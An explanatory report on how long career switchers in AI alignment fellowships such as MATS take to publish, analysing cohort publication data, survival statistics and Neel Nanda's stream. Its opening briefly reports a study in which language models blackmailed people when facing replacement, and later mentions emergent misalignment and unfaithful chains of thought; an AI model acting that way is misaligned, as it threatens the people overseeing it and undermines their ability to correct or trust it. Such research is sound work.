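# How long career switchers take to produce alignment research in fellowship programmes

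## What ramp-up time means and how alignment fellowships work

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Much of it consists of experiments on existing language models. Past projects from the fellowship run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, are fair examples. In one, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information, and recorded harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when a model faced replacement or conflicting goals. In another, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference if both had started from the same base model. Fellows have also released a tool for mechanistic interpretability, research that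 explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. The tool partly traces the internal steps by which a model reaches an answer.

Some alignment research is closer to mathematics. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, wants a mechanistic theory of how neural networks behave. It looks for fellows with a strong mathematical background, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

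An alignment fellowship is a paid research placement of a few months under an experienced researcher, called the mentor. Many fellows are career switchers, here meaning people who trained or worked outside alignment and machine-learning research, such as physicists, mathematicians and software engineers. Cohorts also include machine-learning students and people who have published before, so figures for a whole cohort don't describe career switchers alone.

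How long a career switcher needs before producing research matters to anyone who plans to add researchers quickly. MATS, the non-profit that runs one of the main fellowships, moved to three programmes a year in 2026 to expand capacity. A funder who backs such an expansion needs to know how early to pay for it. If switchers take five months to produce a first paper, a cohort that starts in autumn adds to the field's output by the following spring. If they take fifteen months, the funder should have started a year ago, or should spend the money on people who already have the training. Counting papers could also lead a funder to overestimate how many people can lead projects, because someone who has co-written a paper on a mentor's idea may still be far from leading one.

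### What a fellowship provides

Most obviously, fellowships provide money. Autumn 2026 fellows at MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) receive $5,000 a month, along with housing, meals and travel, and a computing budget of $8,000 a month for processors and model access. Anthropic's four-month programme funds computing at about $15,000 a month, and it offered a stipend of $3,850 a week to the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. This support lets a software engineer leave a job for the duration and run experiments that would be expensive to fund from savings.

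The mentor's contribution is harder to measure. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, with messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours a week is not unusual, while one biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and warns that he will not debug code. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help with planning and stalled projects.

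Often the mentor supplies the research problem too. MATS divides its programme into streams, each led by one or more mentors, and the way projects are chosen varies between streams. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the project's direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, mentors pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and work on the assigned project begins in week two. The biosecurity mentor who will not debug code lets fellows define their own project, but he has to agree to it.

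Fellows also share an office, and often meals and housing, and they work to a deadline. Halfway through, a MATS fellow writes a plan that covers the danger the project addresses, how the results might reduce it, and what the project will deliver. MATS doesn't require a finished paper, but it expects "a tangible research output" at the end, which in past cohorts has involved a presentation at a closing symposium.

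### From self-study to peer review

Most of the ramp-up time falls outside the programme, starting with self-study. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and MATS mentor, proposes a schedule for this stage. He allows at most one month for the basics, such as coding a small language model and learning the standard techniques. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving on to more ambitious questions in sprints of one or two weeks. On this schedule, the first serious project begins after six to eight weeks. These durations are recommendations rather than measurements, and they may not apply to other branches of alignment because Nanda considers his field unusually easy to learn alone.

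Applicants to MATS wait months between the application deadline and the first day of the programme. For Autumn 2026, MATS took general applications from 12 May to 7 June, evaluated candidates until late July and sent decisions between late July and early August. The programme opened on 28 September, 16 weeks after the deadline. For the Winter 2027 round, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives a deadline of 6 September and a first day of 19 January, more than 19 weeks later. In that round, candidates sit a 20-minute reasoning test, those who reach the coding assessment for empirical research spend three to five hours on it, and mentors then rank the applicants to their streams. Candidates can keep studying while they wait. MATS also says that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times, so this stage can last several rounds for some applicants.

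The main phase is the full-time core of a fellowship. In the Autumn 2026 MATS round, it runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, in Berkeley and London. At MATS's usual 40 hours a week, that is 400 hours of work. Other MATS rounds last 12 weeks.

Fellows who do well can apply for an extension phase, in which they finish or follow up their project with further funding. At MATS the extension lasts six months by default, with an optional six more, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of applicants. MATS (2026) reports that roughly 75% of all fellows continue, and estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. These figures are consistent, since three quarters of a cohort working for 26 weeks adds an average of 19.5 weeks per fellow to a 12-week main phase, or 62% of the total. The length of the main phase is therefore a poor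 measure of how much work goes into a fellow's paper. In the Anthropic stream, fellows often receive funding and mentorship after MATS to complete their project, and this further work usually leads to a paper.

Submission and review come last. A researcher can post a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, as soon as the text is ready. Even here a newcomer needs some help, since the preprint server arXiv requires first-time submitters to obtain an endorsement from an established author, as The Next Web reported. Peer review at the large machine-learning conferences runs to a fixed timetable:

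| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 20 weeks |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 12 weeks |
| ICML 2027 (provisional) | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 14 weeks |

An Autumn 2026 fellow who finished a paper on 4 December could not have it accepted at any of these three conferences until seven months after the programme's first day. The ICLR deadline fell three days before the programme began, and the next deadline in the table, ICML's, comes seven weeks after the programme ends, with decisions in May. Someone who finished the same paper in late August could submit it to ICLR within weeks. Any "time to accepted paper" therefore partly measures where a programme falls in the conference year rather than how fast the fellow learned.

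### Starting points and end points

Ramp-up time is the time from a starting point to a first output. The term is vague unless both are specified, because each can be defined in several ways.

Counting from when a person first studied the field includes all the time they spent, but that date is vague. A physicist may have written machine-learning code for years before reading an alignment paper, and an engineer may have read about alignment for years before running an experiment. The application date is precise, but someone admitted on the third attempt has three of them. The first day of the programme is the easiest date to establish and is the same for nearly everyone in a cohort, but counting from it leaves out all earlier preparation. A programme that admits well-prepared people will therefore look fast on this measure whatever it teaches them.

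The first working experiment is the earliest of the end points, and it can be modest. In one of Nanda's exercises for beginners, the learner runs 32 happy and 32 sad prompts through a small model, then subtracts the average internal activations (the numbers the model computes along the way) for the sad prompts from those for the happy ones. Adding that difference to the activations while the model writes should make its output more cheerful. An engineer could plausibly get this working in the first weeks of study and wouldn't need to show it to anyone.

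A public write-up, such as a blog post or a symposium poster, exposes the work to criticism. A preprint usually also requires a full argument, a comparison with earlier work, and co-authors willing to put their names to it. An accepted paper has also passed peer review, either for a conference's main programme, which makes it a main-conference paper, or for a workshop held alongside it. ICLR does not treat a paper presented at a workshop without published proceedings as already published, so authors can still submit it to the conference. ICLR warns first-time submitters that a typical paper there takes significantly more work than a course project.

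The most demanding end point is choosing a research problem independently. This depends on research taste, the judgement to choose good problems and to know when to abandon a bad one. Nanda counts taste among the slowest skills to acquire and sensibly advises beginners to work around the lack of it, for instance by taking a problem from a mentor. A fellow who does this can reach every other end point first, including publication, so a published paper does not show that the fellow could have found the problem alone.

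### One engineer, nine ramp-up times

Take an invented software engineer who begins to study alignment part-time on 6 January 2025. She applies to a fellowship on 6 March and starts its 12-week main phase on 7 July, six months after her first evening of study. On 26 September, the last day, she puts a write-up of her project online. She posts a preprint two months later, on 26 November, and a conference accepts the paper four months after that, on 26 March 2026. Rounded to whole months, her ramp-up time is any of the following:

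| Counting from | To public write-up | To preprint | To accepted paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (6 January 2025) | 9 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| Application (6 March 2025) | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| First day of programme (7 July 2025) | 3 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The longest figure is five times the shortest, even though all the figures describe the same person and project. "Nine months" appears three times and covers a different period each time, so two programmes could both advertise nine months but be measuring different things. If ramp-up ends when she chooses a problem independently, she may not have finished by March 2026, because her mentor may have supplied the idea.

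Calendar months also don't show how many hours she worked. She studied ten hours a week for 26 weeks, or 260 hours, and the main phase added 480. The nine months from first study to public write-up therefore contain about 18 weeks of full-time work. Someone who could study full-time might do the same work in half the calendar time without learning any faster.

### Censoring

Such figures are also hard to average over a cohort because some fellows have not published yet, and the evaluator cannot tell when or whether they will. The evaluator knows only that their time to publication is longer than the time observed so far, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose an evaluator checks on six hypothetical fellows on 1 July 2026.

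| Fellow | First day | Preprint | Months from first day to preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 July 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 5 |
| B | 1 July 2025 | 1 April 2026 | 9 |
| C | 1 July 2025 | none yet | more than 12 |
| D | 1 January 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 4 |
| E | 1 January 2026 | none yet | more than 6 |
| F | 1 June 2026 | none yet | more than 1 |

Fellows A, B and D published after six months on average, but this average is too low for the whole group because it leaves out C and E, who have already taken longer than that. Saying that half the fellows publish is also misleading, because it means counting F as a failure after one month.

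A simple repair is to set a fixed period and count only people who have been observed for all of it. Five fellows have been observed for at least six months, and two of them posted a preprint within that time, or 40%. The Kaplan–Meier method, common in medical statistics, uses more of the data. Each time somebody publishes, the evaluator takes the fellows who were unpublished and under observation just beforehand and calculates the share who remain unpublished. The evaluator then multiplies these shares together. At month four, four of five remain unpublished; at month five, three of four; and at month nine, when only B and C are still being counted, one of two. The product, 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2, is 3/10. The estimate is therefore that 70% publish within nine months, with a median time of nine months, whereas the median among the three who have published is five months.

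Six people are far too few for a real estimate, and the method assumes that recent fellows will go on to publish at the same pace as earlier ones. That assumption is weaker when a programme changes its admissions or length. C may also have taken an engineering job and never publish. The cohort would then have no meaningful average time to publication, but the share who publish by a given month would still be well defined. Real programmes have the same problem. For example, a count of every MATS fellow to date, made on 7 October 2026, would include the Autumn 2026 cohort in its second week.

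## Publication records of MATS cohorts

MATS has run successive cohorts since late 2021, so a count of published fellows on any single day includes some who started a few months earlier and others who started more than two years earlier. Comparing these groups gives a rough idea of how long a first publication takes. MATS itself mostly reports totals, such as more than 215 research publications in the last four years, with over 17,000 citations, and these don't show how long any one fellow took. Counts by cohort come from an unsigned analysis of uncertain origin and only make sense alongside the programme's history.

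### How the programme grew

The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors, and worked online for five weeks and then in Berkeley for eight (MATS, *Summer 2022*). The summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2023*). There were about 90 fellows and 40 mentors in summer 2024, and 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2025*). The largest cohort so far, in summer 2026, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). Over these four years, the number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four to 1.2. Fellows in different cohorts have therefore not had the same help with their papers, although recent fellows don't necessarily get three or four times as much attention as the first ones did, because several mentors can share a stream.

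In spring 2024, the extension phase lasted four months, and fellows had to secure their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, which both fund AI safety work. Since summer 2025, it has lasted six to twelve months. MATS now arranges the funding, which is $7,680 a month for stipend and housing plus $8,000 for computing.

MATS numbers its cohorts, and winter 2023–24 was the fifth. In its retrospective on the extension that followed, from 1 April to 25 July 2024, MATS calls that phase "MATS 5.1". *Adam Karvonen*, MATS's profile of a fellow from the next cohort, likewise mentions "the MATS 6.1 extension". So 5.0 is the main phase and 5.1 is the extension.

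### An analysis without an author

*MATS fellow selection* (2026) is a collection of 31 short statistical analyses dated 10 May 2026. It evaluates how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows and recommends changes for the autumn round. According to the text, the data come from MATS's own application records, mentors' evaluations, tracker of alumni publications and alumni survey. The collection names no author, is not on MATS's website, and contains no confirmation that MATS published or approved it.

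Some of the tracker's numbers match what MATS has announced elsewhere. It contains 87 fellows from the winter 2026 cohort, the number MATS (2026) gives in its account of that cohort's closing symposium, and 75 from the summer 2025 extension, matching MATS's report at the time that 75 of 98 were continuing. An outsider could have looked up both figures, but the analysis also describes a fault in one of the application forms and gives the number of duplicate records in each year's applicant data, which suggests that its compiler had access to internal files.

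The prose is less reliable than the tables. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the part with the publication counts, the text gives sample sizes of roughly 50 to 80 fellows, but those in its tables range from 21 to 87. One table lists 12 published fellows from winter 2026 and another lists 13. For fellows who did only the main phase in winter 2024–25, the tables give both 19 of 27 and 18 of 26 as published, possibly because one person had no matching application. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the overview of several of the analyses, describes filling gaps in the application data with averages, but the part on publications still describes discarding incomplete records. The summer 2026 programme is also described as having "just started" on 10 May, although it ran from June to August.

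One technical note ends with the words "Saved to project memory", the kind of remark AI coding tools add. Such a tool may therefore have written some of the text, and perhaps nobody checked it against the tables. None of the known discrepancies in the publication counts changes a cohort's share by much more than one percentage point, but errors that produce no visible contradiction could be larger.

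### Who had published by May 2026

The tracker lists publication and citation counts for each fellow in cohorts 5 to 9. The analysis places anyone who took part in several phases under the latest one. A fellow who finished the summer 2025 main phase (8.0) and then joined the extension (8.1) therefore appears only under 8.1, and 8.0 contains only those who did not continue. This probably also explains why the tracker has 584 entries but the table covers only 382 people. Counting the 179 extension fellows once for each phase would account for most of the difference.

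For winter 2026 there is no separate extension group yet, and all 87 fellows appear under 9.0. Comparing them with 8.0 alone would mean comparing a whole cohort with the minority who left after the main phase. It makes more sense to add each pair together:

| Cohort | Main phase only | Extension | Whole cohort | Share with a publication | Months since first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 33 of 51 | 65% | 28 |
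| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 57 of 75 | 76% | 23 |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 56 of 73 | 77% | 16 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 11 |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 | not yet separate | 12 of 87 | 14% | 4 |

The months run from the first day of each cohort's main phase to 10 May 2026. Cohort 5 began on 8 January 2024 and cohort 6 in mid-June 2024. MATS's *Program Overview* gives a start date of 6 January 2025 for cohort 7, and MATS announced a start date of 16 June 2025 for cohort 8. In MATS's timetable for cohort 9, the main phase runs from 5 January to 27 March 2026.

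These dates contradict the analysis's figure of about six months for the winter 2026 fellows to publish. On 10 May, four months had passed since their programme began and six weeks since it ended.

The analysis is also dated only four days after the NeurIPS deadline of 6 May. Fellows who worked towards that deadline would have had almost no time to post a preprint and have it added to the tracker, so the 14% probably understates the share of the cohort with a complete paper.

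The measured time to produce research also depends heavily on the choice of end point. All 87 fellows contributed to the 54 posters presented at the symposium on 28 March. Everyone in the cohort had shown some work in public within 12 weeks of the first day, but six weeks later only one in seven had a publication in the tracker.

### From shares to months

If the five cohorts are interchangeable, cohort 8 shows what cohort 9 will look like seven months later. On that assumption, 14% of participants have a tracked publication four months after the first day of the main phase, and 59% have one after eleven months, so the median time to a first publication is between four and eleven months. Linear interpolation puts it at about nine and a half months, but publications probably cluster around conference deadlines, so this estimate is not accurate to the half month.

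The older cohorts fit this picture less well. If the cohorts were interchangeable, the share of fellows with a publication could only rise with time, but it is 77% at 16 months, 76% at 23 and 65% at 28. Isotonic regression, a standard method for data that should rise steadily, averages neighbouring groups whenever the older one has the lower value. Here it combines cohorts 5, 6 and 7, in which 146 of 199 fellows (73%) had published. The fitted curve rises from 14% at four months to 59% at eleven and 73% at sixteen, then stays flat. On that curve, half of the fellows who ever publish have done so after about seven and a half months.

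In a mixed cohort, a typical first publication therefore comes several months to a year after the programme starts. Counting from the application deadline instead adds about three months for cohort 9, whose deadline was 2 October 2025. The straight-line estimate of the median would then be between twelve and thirteen months, excluding any self-study before the application.

About a quarter of the older fellows had nothing in the tracker after 16 months or more. Some may have taken jobs in which they do not publish. Others may have produced a different kind of work, since MATS also trains people in policy and governance, the subject of eight of the 54 posters in winter 2026. A memo for legislators can be a good result of a fellowship even though it is not a research paper.

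### Five groups, each observed once

This reconstruction is not a true survival curve, because the Kaplan–Meier method needs the month in which each person published, but the tables show only whether a fellow had published by the time someone counted. A fellow from cohort 6 with one paper might have finished it after five months or after twenty. The dates on MATS's website can't supply the missing months, because some are implausible. For example, the website gives 7 May 2026 as the date of a paper by a fellow from summer 2022, although the paper already has 144 citations.

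The cohorts also differ. Cohort 5 had a four-month extension, while many fellows in cohort 8 were still in a much longer one when the analysis appeared. The number of applicants and the number of mentors per fellow both rose between the two cohorts. A later cohort might therefore publish faster or slower than an earlier one did at the same stage.

Placing people under their latest phase also distorts the shares. If a fellow joined in winter 2024–25, published a paper in autumn 2025 and returned for winter 2026, the analysis would count her in cohort 9, as though she had published within four months. It would also leave her out of cohort 7, where she should count as having published.

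Such moves may explain why some fellows are missing from the older cohorts. MATS had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 (cohort 5), but the table has 51. Nearly all of the gap is in the extension, which accepted 36 people but has 25 in the table. The share of the cohort who published would rise from 65% to 71% if all twelve missing fellows had published, and fall to 52% if none had. Summer 2024 (cohort 6) had about 90 fellows, 75 of them in the table, which gives a range of 63% to 80%. The two ranges overlap, so the missing fellows could entirely account for cohort 5's apparently lower share.

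Some publications in the tracker may also have begun before the fellows joined MATS. The citation counts are weak evidence of this. Cohort 9 averages 2.2 citations per fellow. If that average covers all 87 people, they have about 190 citations in total, or 16 for each of the twelve who had published, within about four months of their first day. The fellows from summer 2025 who left after the main phase average 0.9, though they started seven months earlier. One popular paper with several fellows among its authors could produce this pattern, but so could papers that fellows wrote before they arrived. Adam Karvonen, the fellow in MATS's profile, spent his extension working on a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking down a model's internal activations into more interpretable parts. He had done independent interpretability research before joining, including a paper called ChessGPT,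 so his first paper from MATS would not have been his first overall.

Older papers and returning fellows make the programme look faster than it is, while delays in updating the tracker make it look slower, especially for the newest cohort. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger, so the range of four to eleven months is approximate at both ends.

### The extension phase

In every cohort where the comparison is possible, extension fellows were more likely to have published than those who left after the main phase. The gap is largest for summer 2024, at 94% against 62%, and smallest for winter 2024–25, at 80% against 70%. Some of the gap must be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who was admitted to the extension. In spring 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied, based on mentors' endorsements, outside funding and the quality of their research plans. Fellows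 with a promising project were more likely to get in, and they might have published anyway.

Still, the fellows' accounts to MATS suggest that the extra months matter. Most had applied for the extension because, after ten weeks, they felt they were only starting to build momentum and were far from publishable results. They described the main phase as a time to get their bearings and start a project, and the extension as the time to finish experiments and write. Submission deadlines encouraged this division. NeurIPS papers were due on 22 May 2024 and papers for an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability on 29 May, about 19 and 20 weeks after the main phase began and well after it ended.

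About 75% of these extension fellows published something, including blog posts and code. The MATS retrospective is inconsistent about how many published a peer-reviewed paper. Its body gives 57% of the whole group, but its summary gives 57% of those who published anything, which would be 43% of the group. Both versions are based on small samples. At the end of the extension, 16 people answered a survey, and 18 took part in interviews and surveys about five months later, roughly eleven months after the main phase began. If the respondents were typical, around half of the extension fellows had a peer-reviewed paper by then.

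The tracker shows something similar for summer 2025, where 63% of extension fellows had a publication after eleven months. The comparison is loose because one count includes blog posts and the other comes from a database of publications and citations. Mentors had been more optimistic about the winter 2023–24 cohort as a whole, judging 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed capable of a first-author paper at a top conference. Fellows with that ability may still not publish, because they run out of money, take a job or have a result that doesn't hold up.

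### Any publication or a top conference paper

The tracker does not distinguish preprints from papers at leading conferences. The only source that does is a survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025, which the same unsigned analysis summarises. Respondents reported whether they had published anything since MATS and whether they had a paper at a top-tier conference. Of the 123 respondents, the analysis includes the 106 from cohort 4 or later.

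Among the 20 respondents from the winter 2024–25 extension, 75% had a publication but only 30% had a top-tier paper. Other groups were smaller still, with just four people from the spring 2024 extension, so that one different answer would move the result by 25 percentage points. Converting the percentages back into people and adding main phase and extension together gives somewhat steadier numbers:

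| Cohort | Respondents | Any publication | Top-tier conference paper | Months since first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (summer 2023) | 10 | 7 | 3 | about 24 |
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 18–21 |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 23 | 17 | 10 | 12–15 |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 30 | 22 | 9 | 6–9 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 33 | 12 | 6 | 0–3 |

Altogether, 68 of the 106 had a publication (64%) and 35 had a top-tier paper (33%). Treating the publication rate as a top-conference acceptance rate would therefore overstate acceptances roughly twofold. Part of the gap comes from the wait for conference decisions. A fellow who began in January 2025 and submitted to NeurIPS in May would still have been waiting for most of the quarter in which the survey ran. The estimates are also uncertain. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the 30% figure for the 20 people in the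 winter 2024–25 extension would run from about 15% to 52%.

The alumni who responded were almost certainly not representative of their cohorts, because answering was voluntary and people with something to report are more likely to answer. All ten respondents from cohort 5 had published, but the tracker shows a publication by the following May for only 65% of that cohort. The analysis also treated blank answers as "no", which lowers the reported publication rate. Nobody can correct for this because the number of blanks is unclear, but the cohort 5 result suggests that voluntary response has the stronger effect.

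The strangest answers come from cohort 8, whose main phase started on 16 June 2025. Six of its 33 respondents said they had a top-tier conference paper by the end of September. Conference review is slow enough that research begun at MATS in June could hardly have been accepted by then, so these respondents were most likely counting earlier research, or perhaps workshop papers. Some of the other answers probably have the same flaw, so the survey cannot be used to measure how long a newcomer takes to produce a conference paper after starting MATS.

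### No figures by former occupation

Neither the tracker nor the survey lists physicists, mathematicians or software engineers separately. MATS tells applicants that many successful fellows come from fields such as mathematics and physics, but gives no publication rates for them. MATS appears not to have followed its spring 2024 retrospective with one for the cohorts from summer 2024 onwards, and its 2024 alumni survey covered people who had finished before winter 2023–24.

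The missing breakdown matters because the cohorts are mixed. Almost half of the winter 2023–24 fellows, for instance, were students, some of them already doing doctorates. If, for illustration, half of cohort 8 were career switchers and 80% of the other half had published after eleven months, the rate among the switchers would have to be just under 40% for the whole cohort to reach 59%. Most switchers would then still have no publication, although most fellows in the cohort had one.

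In the two most recent cohorts, the best single predictor of whether a fellow published was a score for the publications they had when they applied. Many career switchers have few or none in machine learning, so they probably take longer than the cohort figures suggest. The difference could be small, though, and engineers who join a project that mainly needs good code could take less time.

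## From a 12-hour task to a paper in Neel Nanda's MATS stream

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has published more detail about his MATS stream than MATS has about its cohorts. He has given the dates of each stage, the hours the application takes and the backgrounds of 33 fellows, so readers can trace a newcomer's path from application to paper. The figures are his own counts, and he gave most of them while recruiting applicants.

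### Four stages

In the round that opened in August 2025, each applicant picked a problem in mechanistic interpretability, worked on it for about 12 hours and sent Nanda a write-up. The limit was 20 hours, plus two for a summary, and any time spent studying beforehand didn't count. Nanda wanted a hypothesis about a model, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both. He encouraged applicants to use language models throughout, whereas MATS may disqualify people who use them without permission to write its general application.

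About 32 applicants then entered a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks they worked part-time, reading papers and trying projects of a few days each. They spent the last two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose about eight people to continue, largely based on their sprints. For winter 2023–24, MATS had planned a similar but slightly shorter format for his applicants, with two weeks of learning and a two-week sprint that also informed its admissions.

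The research phase took place in person in Berkeley over 12 weeks. Each pair of fellows wrote one paper and met with Nanda for an hour and a half a week. Fellows could then take an extension of three to twelve months to finish the paper and sometimes write a second. MATS lists its extension as six to twelve months, so Nanda's range may include people who left early.

Some people who don't reach the research phase still produce a paper. In the summer 2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers, and five found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now works for Nanda and has his own stream, also interviews sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take.

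### Sixteen weeks of work in thirty weeks

Nanda repeated the format for summer 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the dates for that round and the number of places, again about 32 at first and then about eight. The table assumes 40 hours a week for the full-time weeks and 20 for the part-time weeks, for which Nanda gives no figure.

| Stage | Hours of work | Winter 2026 round | Summer 2026 round |
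|---|---|---|---|
| Application task | 12–22 | due 29 August 2025 | due 23 December 2025 |
| Exploration phase | 140 | 29 September – 31 October 2025 | 2 February – 6 March 2026 |
| Research phase | 480 | 5 January – 27 March 2026 | 1 June – 21 August 2026 |

The total is 632 to 642 hours, or about 16 full-time weeks. In calendar time, the winter round took 30 weeks from the application deadline to the end of the research phase, and the summer round took more than 34. Fellows spent about 14 weeks of the winter round and 18 weeks of the summer round waiting for the next stage to begin. Someone who kept a job until the research phase could earn money or study during the wait.

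An extension adds much more to the total work time than the application does. A three-month extension brings the total to about 29 weeks, and a twelve-month one to about 68. If the extension starts two weeks after the main phase, as is usual at MATS, a winter fellow would finish 10.5 to 19.5 months after the application deadline.

Peer review adds more time. The research phase of the winter round ended less than six weeks before the NeurIPS deadline of 6 May 2026. A pair who met that deadline would have heard on 24 September, almost 13 months after applying. The summer pairs finished five weeks before the ICLR deadline and will have their decisions on 16 December, just under 12 months after applying. They could therefore have an accepted paper sooner after applying, even though their programme took longer. Nanda says that people totally new to the field can often publish a top conference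 paper in a few months, but on these dates that can only be the time it takes to write the paper.

MATS has since opened a winter 2027 round, which runs from 19 January to 10 April, but its general announcement does not include a separate timetable for Nanda's stream.

### What the fellows published

In August 2025, Nanda gave three different accounts of how many fellows publish at least one co-first-author paper (one on which they share the leading credit) at a top machine-learning venue. He wrote that the typical fellow does, that "almost all" fellows in recent cohorts had, and that "all recent scholars" had. In the third account, he named the venues as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML.

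The strongest wording can't be literally true of every recent fellow, because the summer 2025 cohort was still at work. "Almost all" is harder to rule out. Nanda counted more than 30 MATS papers under his supervision and 15 papers at top conferences, and noted that many of the 30 were too recent to have finished peer review. His four most recent cohorts had 33 members. Assuming these include the eight from summer 2025, the other three cohorts had 25 members, who would need 13 papers if each pair wrote one. The 15 top-conference papers are enough only if at least 13 came from these three cohorts, which is possible given that he had been mentoring for about three years by then.

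ML Anthology's public bibliography *Nanda, Neel* confirms where some of the papers appeared. A study of how models recognise things they know about was at ICLR 2025, and two papers on methods for breaking down a model's activations were at ICML 2025. A paper on unfaithful chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) is listed under an ICLR workshop, and a survey of open problems is listed under a journal. Nanda's papers therefore don't all reach a main conference, at least not at first. The bibliography doesn't identify MATS fellows or shared first authorship, so it can't show whether a whole cohort published.

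The unsigned analysis of MATS admissions cannot either. It leaves Nanda's stream out of its comparisons between streams because he selects fellows through a separate process.

His list of highlights is also a poor guide to what beginners achieve. He introduces it by saying that even people totally new to mechanistic interpretability do excellent research in the programme, but the list includes the ICLR paper on what models know, whose first author, Javier Ferrando, was not new to the subject. Ferrando also led the overview of interpretability techniques that Nanda recommends to beginners.

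Even with these reservations, the claimed rate is far above that of MATS as a whole, where 35 of 106 respondents to the 2025 alumni survey reported a top-tier conference paper. Nanda's fellows all work in a field where conference papers are the usual output, and many stay for an extension. He also selects the best eight of 32 candidates after watching them do research, which would raise the rate even if he taught them nothing.

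### Ten clear career switchers among 33

Nanda gave the backgrounds of all 33 fellows in the four cohorts. The last column applies this report's definition of a career switcher.

| Background | Fellows | Career switcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning PhD student or recent graduate | 9 | No |
| Undergraduate | 7 | Unclear |
| Former software engineer | 5 | Yes |
| Machine-learning master's student | 3 | No |
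| Independent researcher | 3 | Unclear |
| Quantitative trader | 2 | Yes |
| Machine-learning postdoc | 1 | No |
| Neuroscience postdoc | 1 | Yes |
| Physics PhD student | 1 | Yes |
| Former entrepreneur | 1 | Yes |

Ten fellows were clearly switchers and 13 had trained in machine learning. The other ten could belong to either group, so switchers made up between 30% and 61% of the fellows. Only one fellow was a physicist. Nanda described none of them as mathematicians, although some of the undergraduates or traders may have studied mathematics.

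We can infer something about switchers from a publication rate close to 100%, even without a breakdown by background. Suppose that 30 of the 33 eventually publish a conference paper. Even if all three who don't are switchers, seven of the ten clear switchers will have published one. We can't make the same inference from the 59% rate for the whole summer 2025 cohort. However, the argument depends entirely on Nanda's "almost all", and ten people is a small group.

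He also wrote that five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had "minimal prior mech interp experience". These five weren't necessarily career switchers. Someone with a four-year doctorate in image recognition might never have examined a language model's internal activations, but would already know how to train a network, debug the training code and write a conference paper. Nanda doesn't say how many of the five had this kind of background. All five had completed the application task and a research sprint by the first day of the research phase.

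### Two projects from summer 2025

These newcomers' projects give a rough test of the schedule. Applications to the stream closed on 28 February, according to Nanda's post *MATS applications research directions I'm currently excited about*, which listed reasoning models first among his suggested topics. The main phase ran from 16 June to 22 August 2025. Nanda reported that by the midpoint, around 20 July, some newcomers had explored new ways of interpreting reasoning models. Others had helped explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. *MIT Technology Review* had interviewed them about it.

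The reasoning project is probably the one led by Paul Bogdan, a fellow in the stream. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and Bogdan and his colleagues tested which parts of it affect the result. One test was to discard the second half and have the model rewrite it many times. Another was to delete every sentence of a certain type and have the model replace each one. Both tests involve running an existing model repeatedly, so the researcher doesn't have to train a new one.

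In the other project, probably the one led by Edward Turner, the fellows asked why the bad behaviour spreads. They found that the model could have learned only the narrow task, but that this solution was in some sense less efficient and less stable than becoming generally bad.

Both projects had results worth announcing about five weeks after the main phase began and about 20 weeks after the application deadline. The 20-week figure is more informative, because the exploration phase came before 16 June and fellows can carry a sprint project into the research phase. Nanda chose to advertise these successes, so a typical pair probably took longer.

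### What to learn first

Nanda's self-study schedule follows a similar order, with a month of basics, then mini-projects, then longer sprints. He counts the month as about 200 hours of work for someone who already knows some Python and introductory machine learning. One of the standard techniques to learn in that time is activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Another is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect whether a concept is present in the activations.

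For the mini-projects, Nanda suggests repeating a published result, extending it slightly (for instance, by testing it on a newer model), and afterwards spending at least an hour reviewing what went wrong. After each longer sprint, he advises continuing the project only if it is going very well.

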